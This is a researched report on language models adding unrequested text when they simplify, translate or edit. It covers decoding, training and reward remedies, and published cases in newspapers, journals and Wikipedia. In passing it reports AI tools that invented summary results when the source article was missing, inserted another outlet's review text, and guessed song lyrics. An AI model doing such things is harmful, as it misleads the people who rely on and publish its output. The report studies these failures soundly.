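*Constrained Decoding* (2026) is more favourable to constrained decoding. It finds that constrained decoding consistently performs better than unconstrained decoding when the prompt asks for the same format that the software enforces. It argues that the software then excludes only invalid outputs, so it shouldn't make the model worse. But it also finds that reasoning inside JSON can be worse than reasoning in free text.

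Many open-weight models do worse when they have to write JSON instead of free text, but the October results suggest that enforcing JSON does no further harm when the prompt already requests it. Separating these two effects makes the results easier to reconcile. Enforcement is riskier when the model would otherwise have written a paragraph, because the software forces it to start with a brace and continue from an opening to which it assigned a low probability.

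For reasoning tasks, one solution is to let the model reason in free text and then convert the result to JSON. This is less suited to preventing additions, because the free text can contain comments that must then be identified and removed in the second step. A separate reasoning field that the software discards is simpler. Simplifying a sentence usually needs little reasoning, but *The Format Tax* found losses in writing as well, so users of open-weight models should check whether JSON makes their simplifications worse. None of these comparisons counted unrequested additions.

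### Training

Fine-tuning can almost eliminate extra sentences. The Amsterdam team fine-tuned BART, an older and smaller type of model, on pairs of sentences from medical abstracts and their plain-language summaries. The resulting model added extra content for only six inputs. A second version, which first chose whether to copy, rephrase, split, merge or delete each sentence, did so for only one.

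Largey and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the same collection and got the 4.3% baseline, so good data isn't enough. The design of the models may partly explain the difference. BART processes the source in one part of the network and generates the output in another, while Llama generates its response as a continuation of the prompt. The training format also matters. The first Mistral model that Largey and colleagues fine-tuned sometimes wrote more than the source and often hallucinated. They attribute this to badly formatted instructions and overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely.

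The best evidence about training data comes from two BART models that the Amsterdam team trained for whole abstracts. The first was trained on original pairs of abstracts and summaries, and the second on a version of the collection that excludes summary content with no match in the abstract. The first model added extra content in 182 of 666 outputs (27%) and the second in 103 (15%). Models trained on summaries with unsupported background apparently learn to add some themselves. However, the second model's SARI score was almost 5 points lower, whichever set of reference summaries the organisers used.

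Developers can also correct preference training for length. A simple method subtracts a penalty from the reward:

R_new(x, y) = R(x, y) − λ · L(y)

Here R is the original reward for response y to prompt x, L is the response's length in tokens, and λ is the penalty per token. The penalty depends only on length. Suppose a closing remark of 10 tokens adds 0.3 to the original reward, and a useful definition of 40 tokens adds 0.8. With a penalty of 0.025 per token, the remark still raises the penalized reward by 0.05, while the definition lowers it by 0.2, so training would encourage the remark and discourage the definition.

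In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues described earlier, a length penalty made a small model's answers shorter but also less accurate. A better reward would penalise only text that doesn't help with the task, but raters would have to recognise such text reliably, and annotators often disagree about it.

### The cost of overcorrection

Tests of these remedies need to measure how much useful output they remove, as well as how much unrequested text they prevent. A system that returned every source sentence unchanged would have had no extra sentences in Task 2.3, but it would not have helped a lay reader. The BART model with only six additions mostly deleted text, so it cannot have explained much.

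A text can sometimes convey the content of an explanation without a separate definition. One of Condrey's examples shortens "dyspareunia (difficult or painful sexual intercourse)" to "pain during sex". This isn't possible for every term. The Amsterdam team's prompt mentions "myoclonic", which describes sudden, involuntary muscle jerks, as a word to keep if it has no exact simple equivalent. A reader who doesn't know the word then needs a definition, which a prompt that forbids explanations would prevent.

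A system that processes sentences separately can also repeat explanations. In the Amsterdam example, the Llama model explained twice in one paragraph that thrombolysis is a treatment. A rule that banned all definitions would remove the helpful first explanation along with the redundant second one. It would be better to give the model the whole paragraph and ask it to explain each term once.

If a model may output only a simplification, the most serious loss would be warnings about errors in the source. For example, if a copying error cut a sentence off after "The drug reduced deaths by", the model couldn't include a warning that the number is missing. It might return an incomplete sentence, leave out the result or invent a number. A warning would help the user get a correct simplification, so it shouldn't count as out of scope.

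A ban on comments can also hide the model's mistakes. In the WMT audit, for example, a ban might have removed Claude 3.5's note about changing a price's currency but left the wrong currency in the translation.

Structured output can preserve such warnings without mixing them into the result:

```json
{"simplified": null, "source_problem": "The sentence ends before the number."}
```

The software can show the warning to a person instead of publishing it as part of the simplification. The second field should be empty when there is nothing to report, because a model that has to fill it every time may invent problems. The prompt also needs to explain which problems belong there, or the model could use the field for opinions about the source.

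## Reports from systems in use

Most published examples of unrequested text seem to occur because someone asks a chatbot to write or edit something, copies the whole response, and publishes it without reading it closely. Newspapers, academic journals and Wikipedia have published such text, and some publishers have explained how it happened.

### Chatbot comments in the news

On 12 November 2025 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn printed a business report, "Auto sales rev up in October", whose last paragraph was written by a chatbot to its user. In it, the chatbot offered to write "an even snappier 'front-page style' version" and asked whether to do that next. Mothership's *Pakistan news outlet admits to using AI to edit article* (2025) reproduces the paragraph. The words "even snappier" suggest that someone had asked the chatbot to make the report livelier, and that it had done so before adding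 the offer.

Readers noticed the paragraph in the printed paper, and many ridiculed Dawn on social media. KGTV's *Fact or Fiction* confirms that the case was real and that the editor apologised. Dawn removed the paragraph from the online edition and added an editor's note, which a reader copied into a forum thread started by wg0, *Pakistani newspaper mistakenly prints AI prompt with the article*. In the note, Dawn called the extra text "junk", acknowledged that editing the report with AI had broken its own policy, and announced an investigation.

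Several similar cases followed in 2026. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, keeps a running list of AI mistakes for the trade publication Press Gazette. Four of them involve a chatbot's remarks to its user:

| Outlet | Likely task | Added text | How it came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Daily, April 2026 | Write an article | An opening statement that the model had its sources and would now write, with "exactly 4-5 inline hyperlinks" | The news site Futurism investigated the publisher | The publisher reportedly stopped publishing after Futurism's wider findings |
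| The Telegraph, May 2026 | Suggest subheadings for a story about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping | An introduction to "two additional subheads" that would keep a "broadsheet pace" | Not reported | The paper removed the paragraph and declined to comment |
| Marie Claire Australia, July 2026 | Refine the wording of an article about a film of *The Odyssey* | A remark that the new version felt "a little tighter and more magazine-style" | Not reported | The publisher removed the article but said the reporter had followed its AI policy |
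| Bristol Live, July 2026 | Rewrite a story for Facebook | A note that the user had given no specific instructions, and an offer of other headlines or a shorter version | Facebook users pointed it out in the comments | Someone deleted the paragraph |

Some of this text was in scope in the original chat. If a Telegraph journalist had asked for more subheadings, only the sentence introducing them was extra. The Bristol Live chatbot had to guess what its user wanted, so mentioning the missing instructions was reasonable, but offering headlines was less necessary. In the Space Daily case, the model wrote the sentence before starting the article. The exact number of hyperlinks probably came from the model's instructions, so the sentence may be an example of leaked instructions as well as an unrequested comment.

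A comment that input is missing can prevent a worse mistake. In May 2026, a journalist at the Danish newspaper Berlingske used an AI tool to summarise expert quotes from an earlier article. According to Tobitt, the tool never received that article and made up its results. Berlingske removed seven paragraphs, corrected two quotes and suspended the journalist. If the tool had replied only that the article was missing, the journalist would have had no made-up results to publish.

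The cases also show a lack of human review. Anyone who read Dawn's report to the end, or the first sentence of the Space Daily article, should have seen the problem. Rules about AI made little difference by themselves. Dawn prohibited this use of AI and Marie Claire Australia's publisher allowed it, but both needed someone to read the final version.

### Journal articles

Some academic papers contain the same kind of text, although they normally pass through more checks than news reports. In *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, Glynn (2024) analysed the first 500 papers in Academ-AI, a public collection of suspected cases. Glynn found them by searching Google Scholar for phrases typical of chatbots and checking a list from Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn research. Glynn then read each match in context and excluded those with an innocent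 explanation.

| Feature of the text | Share of the 500 papers |
|---|---|
| "I", "me" or "my", referring to the chatbot | 55.2% |
| Mention of when the model's knowledge ends | 49.0% |
| "Certainly, here" | 31.8% |
| Advice to consult newer or more authoritative sources | 20.6% |
| "You" or "your", referring to the user | 13.8% |
| "Regenerate response" | 11.6% |
| Statement that the writer is a language model | 8.6% |
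| Statement that the model lacks access to information | 8.6% |

A paper can have several of these features, and the average paper has about two. The shares don't show which additions are most common in the literature, because Glynn used some of the same phrases to find the papers. "Regenerate response" was the label of a button in early versions of ChatGPT, not an addition by the model. It appears in 58 papers, apparently because people copied it along with the text.

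The chatbot's remarks sometimes reveal the original request. A paper on lithium batteries began with "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic", so one of its authors had presumably asked for an introduction. The journal later retracted the paper. A paper on communication between vehicles included a request, meant for the chatbot's user, for more details so that "I can offer more specific insights".

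In another case, the button label "regenerate response" appeared in the reference list of an education paper in PLOS ONE. This led editors to check the whole list, and they found that 18 of its 76 references did not seem to exist. They retracted the paper.

Only 15 of the 500 papers (3.0%) had been corrected or retracted when Glynn analysed them. Journals retracted six, published formal corrections for five, and changed five without a public notice, including one that also received a formal correction. The formal notices appeared a median of 104 days after publication. Only one of the five formal corrections brought the article into line with the journal's rules on disclosing AI use.

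Glynn also found that journals with a suspected case had higher citation scores than other journals in the same database, and treats this as a paradox because well-regarded journals should have better checks. But these journals also published far more papers, with a median of 363 in 2023 against 42 for the rest, so they had many more chances to appear in the collection at least once. The comparison therefore doesn't show that highly cited journals check their papers less carefully.

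### Medical and legal texts

Several of Glynn's examples come from medicine, where an added sentence could affect someone's treatment. A chatbot's apology for lacking "real-time information or patient-specific data" interrupted the conclusion of a case report about a four-month-old patient. The journal removed the paper but stated that AI use was not the reason. An article on HIV included advice to consult recent literature or speak with specialists. Although harmless to patients, this advice is of little use to specialists, who would read such an article to learn about the recent literature.

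A review of a possible COVID-19 treatment describes the clinical evidence as limited "as of my last knowledge update in September 2023". The remark does not belong in a journal, but readers can infer from it that the claim probably came from a model's training data and not from a search of the literature. Deleting the remark would make the article look better without making the claim more reliable. The journal published an erratum but left the sentence in the article.

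Glynn does not report that any of these sentences changed the advice a patient received, and this would be hard to tell from a collection of papers. The legal cases Glynn mentions are not examples of out-of-scope generation. In two of them, lawyers cited court decisions that did not exist. Those citations were hallucinations, but they were part of the argument the lawyers wanted to make.

An experiment could directly measure how unrequested additions affect whether readers follow advice. Suppose a model simplifies a leaflet that tells patients to finish a course of antibiotics, and adds, "Most people feel better after three days." The sentence may be true, but some readers might take it as permission to stop early. Researchers could give half the participants the leaflet with that sentence and half the leaflet without it, then ask when they would stop taking the tablets.

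### Wikipedia's rule

In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule, G15, that makes text addressed to a chatbot's user a reason to delete a page. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* describes the rule as a response to a flood of AI-generated articles. Heise's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains that deleting an article normally requires seven days of discussion. Under G15, an administrator can delete one immediately.

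*WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies* describes a Wikipedia rule for immediately deleting pages that only a language model could plausibly have written and that editors can assume nobody has properly reviewed. Editors look for three indicators. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing lists the first as communication intended for the user, and the other two concern citations. Vaguer signs, such as a promotional tone, aren't enough.

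Under G15, a chatbot's remark in an article counts as evidence that the person who posted the page did not read it. The remark itself does little damage, since anyone could delete it in seconds. The volunteers who maintain the guide warn other editors against removing only these signs, because that can hide deeper problems such as invented sources.

Wikipedia editors have collected many examples in their guide to signs of AI writing. In March 2025, the article on the Chinese city of Foshan gained advice on how to write a section neutrally, and two months later the article on the Italian village of Ronco Canavese gained suggestions for photographs that would improve it. In both cases, an editor had apparently pasted a chatbot's advice into the article instead of following it.

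In a 2026 draft about a musician, the chatbot left a comment explaining that it could not find all the lyrics and had "inferred common motifs" from similar songs. A reviewer would need to know this because it means part of the description was guesswork. As with the COVID-19 review, removing the comment but keeping the surrounding text would make the page more misleading.

In March 2026, English Wikipedia prohibited using language models to write or rewrite articles, except to copyedit one's own text or translate articles from other language editions. Stray comments can still appear under both exceptions, because chatbots add them to edits and translations too. Since September, the site's visual editor has also displayed a warning when someone pastes text that contains metadata from a major chatbot. The warning lets people check the text before they publish it, but a comment without the metadata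 would probably not trigger it.

### When software receives the text

A person can usually recognise a chatbot's remark and delete it, but a program that expects JSON and uses a strict parser will reject the whole response if it starts with "Here is the JSON you asked for:". This failure is inconvenient but easy to detect, and the program can retry the request.

Errors are harder to notice when the software still extracts a value. Suppose a benchmark asks for 17 × 3 and its software takes the last number in each response as the answer. A model writes, "The answer is 51. Would you like to see 2 other methods?" The software extracts 2 and marks a correct answer wrong. If this happens often, the benchmark will understate the model's arithmetic ability.

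Wikipedia has examples of both detectable and hidden problems. Chatbots sometimes fill in the date field of a citation with a placeholder such as "2025-XX-XX", which produces an error because the field requires a real date. A placeholder is unfinished content rather than an addition, but the software handles both in the same way. Hidden comments, which are stored in a page's source but don't appear on the finished page, are valid anywhere in the source. In May 2026, a draft about accounting contained a series of hidden comments with advice for its author, some of it wrong, on how to submit the draft and disclose a conflict of interest.

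How often a program receives extra text depends heavily on the prompt. In the translation study described earlier, about two in three translations produced without worked examples came with unwanted text, which a program storing the outputs would have saved.

Even a low rate can become a problem when a task has several steps. Suppose a system extracts the text of a document, translates it, simplifies it, summarises it and writes a headline, using a language model each time. If each step adds stray text in 2% of cases, independently of the others, the share of runs with at least one addition is

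P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵ = 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096

About 9.6% of runs are therefore affected. With 20 steps, the share would be 33%. For the share to stay below 1% with five steps, each step could add stray text in only about 0.2% of cases.

The steps may not be independent, because some documents are more likely than others to trigger additions. Suppose all the additions come from one document in ten, and each step has a 20% chance of adding something to those documents. The average rate per step is still 2%, but only 6.7% of runs are affected. If the same 2% of documents caused an addition at every step, only 2% of runs would be affected, though each would contain five additions.

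An affected run doesn't necessarily produce a faulty result, since a later step might remove the addition. The summary could leave out an irrelevant sentence, for instance. But a later step can also make the addition harder to find. If the translation step adds a false sentence, the simplification step receives it as source text and may simplify it accurately. Comparing the simplification with the translation would then reveal no error, so a detector would have to compare the simplification with the original document.

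### What case reports miss

These reports prove that unrequested text reaches readers, but not how often. Nobody knows how many articles Dawn or Bristol Live had edited with AI before the mistakes, or how many AI-assisted papers Glynn's 500 came from. Tobitt's list also depends partly on tips from readers.

The cases are also a biased sample, because people mostly report text that obviously came from a chatbot. Suppose publishers release 1,000 additions, 100 with a telltale phrase and 900 that read like ordinary text. If readers report half of the first group and 1% of the second, additions with telltale phrases will make up 50 of the 59 reports, or 85%, but only 10% of all additions.

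This bias may explain why most of the cases from newspapers and journals are comments, offers and disclaimers, while most of the additions that SimpleText's organisers printed were invented statements. SimpleText's annotators compared each output with its source, so they could find an invented sentence even if it sounded plausible, but a newspaper's readers rarely have the source. The systems were also different, so the bias may not explain the whole contrast.

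A plausible addition can go unnoticed, as happened with a book review that the New York Times published in January 2026. Alex Preston, a freelance reviewer, wrote a draft and then used an AI tool on it. According to Tobitt, the tool added language from the Guardian's review of the same book, and Preston failed to remove it. The newspaper learned of the problem only because a reader noticed the similarity, and it then stopped working with Preston. The added text contained no offer or greeting, so someone who had not read the Guardian's review would have had little reason to suspect it.

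Publishers could get a better estimate by checking all their AI-assisted articles, including those that nobody has complained about. In 2023, the technology site CNET audited 77 articles written with its AI tool and corrected 41. The corrections covered many kinds of error, so they don't show how often the articles contained unrequested text. To measure that, a publisher would need to keep each original request and response, count the unrequested additions, and check how many remained in the published article.
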